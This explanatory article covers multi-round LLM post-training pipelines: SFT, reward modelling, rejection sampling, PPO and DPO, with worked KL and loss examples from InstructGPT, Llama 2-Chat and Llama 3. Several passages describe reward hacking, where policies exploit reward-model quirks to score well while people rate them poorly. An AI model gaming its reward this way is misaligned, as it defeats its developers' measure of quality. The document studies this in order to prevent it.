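# Multi-round and multi-stage post-training pipelines documented by AI developers

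## What a post-training pipeline is made of

Post-training is the training a developer gives a large language model after pre-training to make it usable as an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. Post-training then changes its behaviour in a series of steps, each with its own data and objective, and developers usually call the series a pipeline. Meta published one for Llama 2-Chat in 2023, and DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came with descriptions of theirs in 2026. The pipelines look quite different, but they draw on a short list of methods.

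### What a base model lacks

A base model continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Lambert (2026) gives a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, asked to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006, gave the right name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped. Both models had the fact, but the base model did not treat the text as a request to answer before stopping.

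*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) attributes the gap between a pretrained model and an assistant to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. An assistant has to keep to constraints ("in two paragraphs or less"), avoid making things up, turn down some requests, and pick the better of two fluent answers. The next-token loss rewards likely continuations, which are often not good answers.

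### The working parts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but developers usually compute it only on the response tokens so that the model does not learn to imitate users. A fixed template marks the speaker of each message.

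SFT shows the model what to write but not what to avoid, and it can teach surface patterns instead of rules. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model was trained to navigate streets using compass directions and then tested with "left" and "right". SFT cut per-step accuracy on that test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. The model was trained on one narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about SFT on a million varied examples, but it helps explain why developers rarely stop at SFT.

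To go further, a developer needs some way of judging what the model writes. Preference data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give any response a score, r, and the usual rule connecting scores to choices is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model scores one response a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training raises the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, a verifiable reward replaces the learned score. This reward depends on whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its unit tests.

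Developers can use judgements to improve a model in several ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the best or the correct ones and trains the model on them as in SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model is treated as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. Training adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely, without first building a filtered dataset. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

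The remaining tools move abilities between models. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. Weight averaging combines several trained copies of a model by averaging their parameters. Distillation and weight averaging can both merge specialists, which are copies each trained for one domain, into a single general model.

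### KL divergence

Reward penalties and distillation losses both need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the standard choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. After further training, it answers "yes" 90% of the time. With P as the new distribution and Q as the old one, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The divergence would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

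The result depends on which distribution comes first. The same shift gives 0.511 with the old distribution first. If training pushes "yes" to 99%, the new-first figure rises only to 0.64, while the old-first figure rises to 1.61 and keeps growing without limit as the probability of "no" approaches zero. Putting the new model first penalizes it for writing things the old model almost never wrote, while putting the old model first penalizes the new one for dropping things the old one wrote.

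In reinforcement learning the developer usually subtracts a KL term, new policy first, from the reward:

total reward = r − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The coefficient λ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves too far can produce text that scores well but reads badly. SFT uses the divergence in the opposite order, since minimising its loss is the same as minimising the divergence from the example data to the model, as Lambert derives. Distillation losses can use either order.

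The penalty's effect varies in practice. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) set λ to 0.001, with divergences typically below 100. The penalty therefore typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and a 0.1-point difference shifts a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. The team suspected that it could have done without the penalty.

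### A chain of stages: InstructGPT

A stage is a step in a pipeline that has its own data and training objective. OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.) set the pattern for chaining stages together. It started from GPT-3 and used human data from about 40 contractors.

The first stage was SFT on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. To provide data for the reward model, labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Finally, PPO trained the SFT model against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, with a KL penalty at each token to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

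Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. But the training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team reversed much of this decline by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the PPO updates. Later pipelines run into the same problem whenever a new stage weakens abilities developed in an earlier one.

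### Rounds, and why developers repeat them

Some developers repeat a set of stages using data from the newly trained model, and each pass through the set is a round. Successive versions of Llama 2-Chat came from successive rounds, while the move from SFT to PPO in InstructGPT is a change of stage. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two InstructGPT stages could be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from the SFT models and only some from PPO models.

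*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the steps in one round. The developer updates a pair of policies on all the data so far, draws a large batch of prompts, samples one response per prompt from each policy, and collects a preference for each pair of responses. Developers could in principle update the policies after every comparison, but updating a large language model takes a lot of compute, so they collect preferences in bulk between updates and a pipeline has only a handful of rounds.

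Developers repeat the process mainly because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves. The reward model was trained on an early policy's responses, most of them mediocre, so its training data included little of the high-scoring text that a trained policy produces. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) makes the same point. Bai and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for optimisation gave consistently higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's quirks.

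In one pipeline, the developers had crowdworkers compare responses from each newly trained policy. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy, repeating this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks.

Each round's policy was trained from the same initial model instead of continuing from the last round's policy. The helpfulness data came in three batches: 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from rejection sampling, and 22,000 from the weekly policies. Quality rose from batch to batch, as measured by the final reward model. The same model's scores favoured the labeller's choice in 74%, 70% and 67% of comparisons, respectively, so the choices were also getting harder.

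To test whether fresher data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings on equal amounts of helpfulness data. They trained one on only the first batch and the other on an even mix of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test rules out dataset size and tuning as explanations, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of rejection sampling. It also doesn't rule out better labelling, since the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, probably improved.

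Developers chain different stages mainly because different skills need different rewards, not because of staleness. A unit test can check code but not tone. Even human preference signals can conflict with each other. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data fixed the reward model, but the balance still mattered for the policy. Some early versions recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure, and the team partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts.

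### What the stages are for

In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) group stages by their effect on behaviour instead of by algorithm. Some stages widen what the model can do, so that useful steps it almost never took become likely enough to matter. Others reshape its behaviour by shifting probability among things it already does with some regularity. Consolidating stages preserve a gained ability or transfer it to another model, usually a cheaper or more general one.

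The survey loosely links these roles to the source of the training text. Off-policy training uses text from elsewhere, such as human demonstrations or a teacher model's solutions, so it can introduce behaviour that the model would not find on its own. On-policy training uses text that the current model has just written. It corrects errors the model actually makes, but has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good solution. This is why SFT commonly comes before reinforcement learning. A weak SFT stage makes reinforcement learning slow and unstable, while an overly narrow one leaves brittle behaviour that is hard to undo.

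These roles are interpretations, and according to the survey, one method can play different roles in different pipelines. Some evidence supports the reshaping label. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, a pattern close to that of picking the best of several samples from the initial model, though they offered this as a conjecture. Lambert thinks the idea that post-training draws out what the base model already holds suits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones now used at the frontier.

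With those cautions, a generic pipeline looks like this:

```
BASE MODEL
   |
   v
WIDEN         SFT on demonstrations or a teacher's outputs
   |
   v
RESHAPE       1. the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts
(one round)   2. people, a reward model or a check judge them
              3. new preference data retrain the reward model, if any
              4. rejection sampling, DPO or reinforcement learning
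                 updates the policy
              -> back to 1 for the next round
   |
   v
CONSOLIDATE   distillation or weight averaging merges checkpoints
   |          (saved copies of the model) or specialists
   v
RELEASED MODEL
```

InstructGPT's pipeline goes through these stages in order, with almost no repetition, and omits the consolidating step. The pipeline for Anthropic's 2022 assistant repeats about weekly. It starts from a model trained to behave as if a prompt full of exemplary dialogues were always present, instead of using SFT on demonstrations.

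## Llama 2-Chat's five versions of rejection sampling and PPO

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat using InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but repeated the later steps to produce five successive versions. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) labels them RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The work took several months, and Meta released the resulting models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

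The first version started from a model whose only post-training was SFT. Meta began SFT with public instruction data, but got notably better results when it set aside millions of third-party examples and used a much smaller set written by annotators hired through vendors. It stopped collecting these at 27,540 examples. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the SFT model, the samples were often just as good, so more written answers seemed unlikely to help much. People can pick the better of two answers even when they could have written neither, so Meta moved its annotation effort to comparisons.

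### One round

An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. To diversify the pairs, Meta took the two responses from different model variants and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. It also compared each new version with its predecessor this way, so the same comparisons also served as a check for regressions. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both helpful and unsafe.

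Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. This was more than eight times the size of Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets combined. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Volume grew as Meta added annotators and they became faster, so the last three batches made up 45% of the total. Annotators started with simple prompts and moved towards harder ones. As the models improved, annotators more often judged the two responses nearly equal.

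Meta then retrained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each started as a copy of a chat model, with a single score in place of the next-token output. This gives the reward model the same knowledge as the chat model and makes it less likely to give high scores to made-up facts. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons plus a sample of safety and open-source ones. The safety model's training data included 10% helpfulness data, which improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

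Both reward models learned from a ranking loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Without the margin m, minimising this loss is the same as raising the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The margin depends on how much better the annotator rated the chosen response. Touvron and colleagues tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from "significantly" down to "negligibly" better) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0).

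If the chosen response already scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss with no margin is 0.31. If the annotator called the chosen response significantly better, the small margin raises the loss to 0.69 and the large margin to 2.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. For a negligibly better response, the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.31.

The margin improved accuracy modestly on the helpfulness test set. For pairs in which one response was rated significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to about 63%. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which could be a problem because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

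The final helpfulness model, which steers all later training, agreed with annotators 63% of the time on average. GPT-4, asked to pick the better response, scored 58.6% on the same test set. Much of the helpfulness model's disagreement with annotators came from near-ties, where it matched them only 54.7% of the time. People also agree with each other less on such pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

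Meta next used rejection sampling. The latest 70B model generated K responses to each prompt, the best reward model at the time scored them, and Meta fine-tuned on the highest-scoring response as in SFT. Only the 70B model generated samples, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected responses, a form of distillation whose effect it left for later study. Meta had to retune the sampling temperature as training progressed, and for an RLHF-trained model, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3.

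Annotators then compared responses from the new model to keep the reward models up to date with the policy, and the cycle began again. Touvron and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that an outdated reward model can quickly lose accuracy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related experiment that kept adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. Training went faster, and the policy did better on a separate evaluation set.

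### How much a larger K helps

Touvron and colleagues do not give the K they used, but a simple example shows how K affects the highest score. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the expected highest score among K responses.

| K | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected highest score |
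|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.25 |

Going from one sample to ten adds 0.77 points with nine extra responses. Going from ten to a hundred adds 0.48 points with ninety extra responses, so each one adds about one-sixteenth as much. Touvron and colleagues plot the same quantities for real samples, averaged over their training prompts, with up to 100 responses per prompt. The maximum reward rises with the number of samples while the median stays level, and they interpret the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response.

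The gap is measured in reward-model points, however, so some of it is error. If half the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality and half from the reward model's mistakes, then on average only half of the selected response's advantage is real. The best of 100 responses would score 1.25 points above the mean but be only about 0.63 points better. When the reward model is stale, error accounts for a larger share of the variance, and drawing more samples does not reduce that share.

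### What changed between versions

The basic round stayed the same, but Meta changed the source of the training samples after V3 and added PPO after V4.

| Version | Source of the selected samples | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | SFT model | Rejection sampling |
| V2 | V1 | Rejection sampling |
| V3 | V2 | Rejection sampling |
| V4 | All earlier versions | Rejection sampling |
| V5 | All earlier versions | Rejection sampling, then PPO |

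Meta changed the source of its training samples in response to forgetting. V3, which was trained only on samples from V2, was better than V2 overall but worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. From V4 on, the team pooled the top-scoring samples from every earlier version, and Touvron and colleagues report that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem. They noticed the regression by reading outputs and published no figures for either the loss or the recovery, so their account is better evidence that forgetting can happen than that pooling fixes it.

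Touvron and colleagues mention that each new version started again from the base model, so V2's improvements could reach V3 only through V2's samples. This helps explain the regression, since V3 had few examples to learn rhyming from if few of the selected responses contained good rhymes. Pooling put the older examples back into the training data.

Meta also added Ghost Attention after V3, because early versions tended to stop following a standing instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", after a few turns. To build training data, the team attached the instruction to every user message and sampled responses from the latest model. It then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned on the result, ignoring the loss on earlier turns. This trained the model to keep following an instruction given only at the start.

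In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention could refer to an assigned hobby or persona every time at turn 2, but only 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it could do so every time through turn 20, the last turn tested. The evaluation covered only hobbies and public figures, both of which were among the training instructions. Ghost Attention also worked in informal tests with new constraints, such as answering only in haiku.

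### PPO on top of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws many responses to each prompt, all from a policy that stays fixed until fine-tuning begins. PPO draws one response per prompt but updates the policy after each batch, so later responses come from an already changed model. For V5, Meta ran PPO on the checkpoint that rejection sampling had produced. The aim was to maximise the average, over prompts p and the policy's responses g, of this reward:

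R(g | p) = R̃c(g | p) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

This is the general penalised reward described earlier, with R̃c as the reward-model score (Meta writes β for λ). Meta set λ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised training and reduced reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

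R̃c combines the safety score Rs and the helpfulness score Rh, both between 0 and 1:

Rc = Rs if the prompt carries a safety tag or Rs < 0.15; otherwise Rc = Rh

R̃c = whiten(ln(Rc / (1 − Rc)))

The logarithm maps the 0-to-1 score back onto an unbounded scale, and whitening rescales the results to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Only the safety score counts for prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw out unsafe responses. For all other prompts, the helpfulness score counts unless the response's safety score is below the threshold.

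Touvron and colleagues report that one detailed answer to a prompt asking how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt has no safety tag, Rc is the helpfulness score of 0.98, because the safety score is above the 0.15 threshold. The logit of 0.98 is 3.89. If the batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, whitening reduces this to 1.45. With λ at 0.005 and a KL divergence of 20, the penalty subtracts 0.1, leaving a final reward of 1.35.

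If the safety score had been 0.14 instead of 0.21, Rc would be 0.14 and the same steps would give −1.51, a strong penalty instead of a strong reward. If the prompt had carried a safety tag, Rc would be the original safety score of 0.21 and the final reward would be about −1.26.

The tags matter because the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. Tags can also keep PPO from penalizing a good refusal. In another published example, the model declined to explain how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the refusal scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. PPO would reinforce that refusal if the prompt were tagged, but would otherwise use the low helpfulness score.

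PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours, whereas annotation took months.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, a later study by Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), casts some doubt on how much PPO adds to repeated rejection sampling. They trained a 7B mathematics model with several methods, using a program to check the answers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with rejection sampling, 52.5% with PPO and 56.3% with GRPO. Their rejection sampling drew new responses from the current model at every training step, whereas Meta did so only once per version, so PPO could have added more in Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues also say that repeated rounds make the two methods less different. Meta later used DPO instead of PPO in Llama 3.

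Xiong and colleagues also found that training only on successes sharply reduced the variety of a model's outputs. A refined form of rejection sampling improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after this loss of variety, and GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, overtook it. A similar loss may have contributed to V3's trouble with rhyme, although nobody has tested this on Llama 2-Chat.

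### Gains from version to version

Meta chose among candidates for each version by their average scores from its latest reward models, and checked the major versions with human evaluations. It also tracked win rates against ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. When scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat's win rate passed 50% on both safety and helpfulness after V3. These results may be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, since Meta had trained it to score well on its reward models. When GPT-4 was the judge, the advantage was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

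The results were closer when human raters compared the 70B model with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters per prompt. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Agreement between raters was near the bottom of the range across Meta's comparisons, as usually happens when two models are close in quality.

The 3.5-point lead also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that Meta had given ChatGPT. When Meta removed it, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%. The test included no coding prompts. Its results support little more than rough parity with ChatGPT on everyday requests in mid-2023.

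### Separating repetition from more data

Later versions were better, but these results don't isolate how much of the gain came from repeating the process. By V5, Meta had far more comparisons, better reward models, and more and harder prompts. It had also pooled samples from earlier rounds and added Ghost Attention and PPO. Safety training was part of the same rounds and changed over them too.

Better reward models alone could account for much of the improvement. Their accuracy was still rising with more data at the end of the project, and Touvron and colleagues expected any gain in accuracy to carry over directly to the chat model. One test would be to train a single version from the SFT model against the final reward models, but that version would still benefit from the earlier rounds, because those reward models had learned from comparisons of later versions' responses. A cleaner test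 would use reward models trained on just as many comparisons of responses from the SFT model alone. Meta published no such test, though Bai and colleagues had run a smaller one in which mixed batches gave better results than data from the initial model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, came closer to isolating the effect. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410M-parameter policy, with a 7B reward model in place of human labellers. Each round produced new preferences on 1,000 instructions. In one arm, they trained each round's reward model only on that round's preferences, so the amount of data never grew, and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time.

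The fourth round clearly outperformed the first. At KL divergences above about 200, the first-round policy's scores from the 7B judge fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive. Fresh data therefore helped even without an increase in quantity. Pooling the data from all rounds worked even better, so quantity mattered too. Most methods gained little after the third round.

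The experiment also supports Meta's decision to restart each version. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised its reward model in the second round and never recovered. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, though it gives up any further progress the old policy might have made. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) similarly avoids continuing training from the previous round's copies of its policy and reward model, and both still improved in a second round. It is uncertain how far Wolf and colleagues' results apply to Llama 2-Chat, whose smallest model is 17 times the size of their policy and whose labels came from people.

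Fresh comparisons can also make a reward model worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study how a policy's responses affect the next reward model. They show that a policy which took this effect into account would maximise:

effective reward = current reward + steering term

The steering term measures how training on a response would shift the reward model towards or away from higher scores for the policy. Standard methods such as PPO leave it out and treat the reward model as fixed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the policy can then move towards bad responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on data from those responses can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. They call this alignment collapse and propose a penalty to prevent it.

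Their proofs assume that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. They report that the penalty prevented collapse in a pipeline built on a 1B Llama model.

Meta checked for a related problem by also scoring its models with a separate reward model trained on open-source preference data. These scores did not diverge from those of Meta's own reward models, and Meta suspected that the repeated updates were helping to prevent this. Meta also kept training its reward models on older comparisons and public datasets, which limited how much any one version of Llama 2-Chat could distort them.

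## Llama 3's six rounds of fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO

For Llama 3, Meta kept the repeated rounds it had used for Llama 2-Chat but replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons, a new reward model, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. Meta chose this fairly simple procedure because it considered reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO less stable and harder to scale. The models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the settings below are mainly those of the 405B model.

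### One round

After each round, Meta deployed several models for annotators to talk to. The models had different data mixes and training recipes, so one might be stronger at code and another at general conversation. At each turn, annotators compared responses from two models and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale, as for Llama 2-Chat. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it or giving the model feedback. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected. Meta made the prompts harder as the models improved.

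Meta next trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. This model started from the pre-trained checkpoint, whereas Llama 2's reward models had started from chat models. Meta also dropped the margin from the ranking loss because its benefit shrank as the data grew. It instead used the annotators' ratings to filter the training data for both the reward model and DPO, keeping only pairs in which the chosen response was rated "better" or "significantly better".

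For rejection sampling, Meta used the best model from the previous round to generate responses (usually 10 to 30) to each annotation prompt, then used the reward model to select one. For some skills, it sampled from the checkpoint that was best at that skill. In later rounds, it added system prompts to steer the tone, style and format of the responses.

Meta then used SFT to train the pre-trained model on the selected responses, synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data. It trained the largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps. As in Llama 2-Chat, each round started from the pre-trained model.

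Meta then ran DPO using only the latest batches of comparisons. At each of the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, it also trained several versions with different data or settings and averaged their parameters. It published no measurement of how much this helped.

### The DPO loss and Meta's changes to it

DPO aims to maximise the same KL-penalised reward as PPO, with β as the weight of the penalty and normally the SFT model as the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses a known formula for the policy that achieves this goal, where x is the prompt and y a response:

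π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, but solving the formula for the reward offers a way around this:

r(x,y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The Z(x) term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Substituting the rest into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response c and a rejected response j:

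L_DPO = −ln σ(β · ln(π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)) − β · ln(π(j|x) / π_ref(j|x)))

The policy's own probabilities now take the place of reward scores.

Meta set DPO's β to 0.1. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so their log-probabilities don't differ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. Multiplying the gap of 20 by β gives 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. The pair's weight in the update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. With β at 0.2, a gap of 10 would give the same loss, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

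The loss's weakness is that it depends only on the gap. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 25, the loss is again 0.13, but the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that, in the extreme case, training can minimise the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

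Meta therefore added the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2:

loss = L_DPO + 0.2 · L_NLL, where L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response

This term is larger when the chosen response becomes less likely, so the two outcomes in the example no longer have the same loss. Meta took the idea from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Llama 2-Chat 70B with school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After one round of training on the same pairs, accuracy was 61.8% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the extra term. The chosen responses became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term.

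Adding an SFT term does not always prevent the chosen response from losing probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this tends to happen when the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly. In one of their tests, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Removing the most similar pairs prevented harmful shifts better than adding an SFT term did. Meta's filter also removed some pairs, but it relied on how people rated the responses, and a model can represent two responses similarly even when their quality is very different.

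Meta's other change was to mask the special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends, leaving them out of the DPO loss for both responses in a pair. When these tokens were included, models began repeating text at the end of a response or stopping abruptly. Meta suspected that this happened because both responses contain the tokens, so the loss pushes the probability of the same tokens up in one response and down in the other. The likelihood term also helped to preserve the format.

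### Old comparisons for the reward model, new ones for DPO

A reward model is trained to score text, and a comparison from an early round still shows which of two responses a person preferred. Adding such comparisons to the training data therefore helps even when the models that wrote the responses are obsolete.

DPO changes the probabilities of the responses in its data. If an early model wrote them, much of the training goes toward suppressing mistakes that the current policy rarely makes, and the policy's newer mistakes may be missing from the data. Meta used recent batches because their responses were closer to what the policy would write. The match was still approximate, since the comparisons came from the previous round's models and DPO began from a newly trained SFT model. But that SFT model had been trained on the best of the previous round's responses, so its own responses should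 have been fairly close to those in the comparisons.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, later measured how much worse Llama 3.1 8B Instruct performs when trained on responses from an outdated version of the model. They varied how often they updated the response-generating model to the latest policy during DPO training, and compared the results with GRPO. They trained separately on mathematics, with a program checking answers, and on ordinary user requests, with a reward model scoring responses.

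| Training | Mathematics accuracy (Math500) | Win rate on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Refreshing every 100 updates was enough in mathematics, where it gave 58.9%. These results suggest that the age of the responses matters more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

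Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but preferred DPO, reporting that it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. Meta gave no figures to support this. Within each round, Llama 3's DPO used a fixed set of comparisons, the arrangement that did worst in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment. However, their model was much smaller than 405B, and they could label new responses immediately with automatic rewards, while Meta had to wait for annotators. DPO may well have been the better choice for Meta in 2024 even if it isn't the better algorithm in general.

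### The data mix and its filters

The SFT data covered a wider range of tasks than the comparisons did. The table leaves out Meta's safety data.

| Category | Share of SFT examples | Share of preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 81.99% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 5.89% |
| Code | 14.89% | 6.93% |
| Exam-like questions | 8.14% | not a separate category |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 5.19% |
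| Long context | 0.11% | not a separate category |

Long-context examples made up about 0.1% of the SFT mix but roughly 5% of its tokens, because they averaged about 38,000 tokens each, compared with 846 for the whole mix. When Meta tried SFT on short examples alone, the model lost much of the ability to handle long documents that it had gained in pre-training. Adding about 0.1% of synthetic long examples gave the best balance between long and short tasks. DPO on short examples alone did not harm long-context ability, perhaps because it ran for fewer steps than SFT.

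Meta adjusted the data mix in every round, repeating some high-quality sources several times and sampling less from others. Models had written most of the data, so it needed heavy cleaning. Data from the early rounds had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, which Meta removed or rebalanced using simple rules.

Meta then applied model-based filters, including a quality filter that used two scores. An example passed if its reward-model score was in the top quarter, or if Llama 3 gave it the highest possible rating for qualities such as accuracy and tone. The two scores often gave different results. In an internal test, accepting examples that passed on either score found the most good ones, though this also lets through more bad examples than requiring both would.

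To measure the difficulty of the fine-tuning data, Meta had Llama 3 70B tag the intentions in each prompt, assuming that prompts with more intentions are more complex. Meta also had Llama 3 rate the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale.

To remove near-duplicates, Meta grouped dialogues by meaning and ranked each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. It then went down each ranking and kept a dialogue only if it was sufficiently different from those already kept, which favoured good, difficult dialogues over similar ones.

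### Code and the limits of self-generated data

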